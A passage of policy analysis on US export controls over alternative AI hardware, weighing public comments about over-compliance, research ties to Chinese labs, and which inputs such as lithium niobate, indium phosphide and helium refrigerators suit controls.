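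Exemptions solve only part of the problem. Another respondent said that companies unfamiliar with complicated rules would "over-comply" and refuse legitimate business, and university lawyers could do the same. The damage could be greater for alternative hardware than for GPUs, because much of the work still happens in universities. American researchers would also lose contact with the Chinese groups behind some of the leading results, such as Peking University's precise analog solver and Tsinghua's photonic chips. Officials would then know less about the technology they were trying to monitor.

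The evidence on substitution is weaker. One commenter said that the 2022 rules had significantly boosted Chinese materials suppliers, but the bureau's summary of the comment includes no figures. The bureau accepted that Chinese companies might try to fill the gaps. It said it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies need but China doesn't make.

That is a sensible test for new inputs too. Thin-film lithium niobate and indium phosphide fail it because of China's role in supplying them. Large helium refrigerators may pass, but American controls on them would need European support. Superconducting AI computers are so far from the market that governments can wait for a working system before seeking that support.
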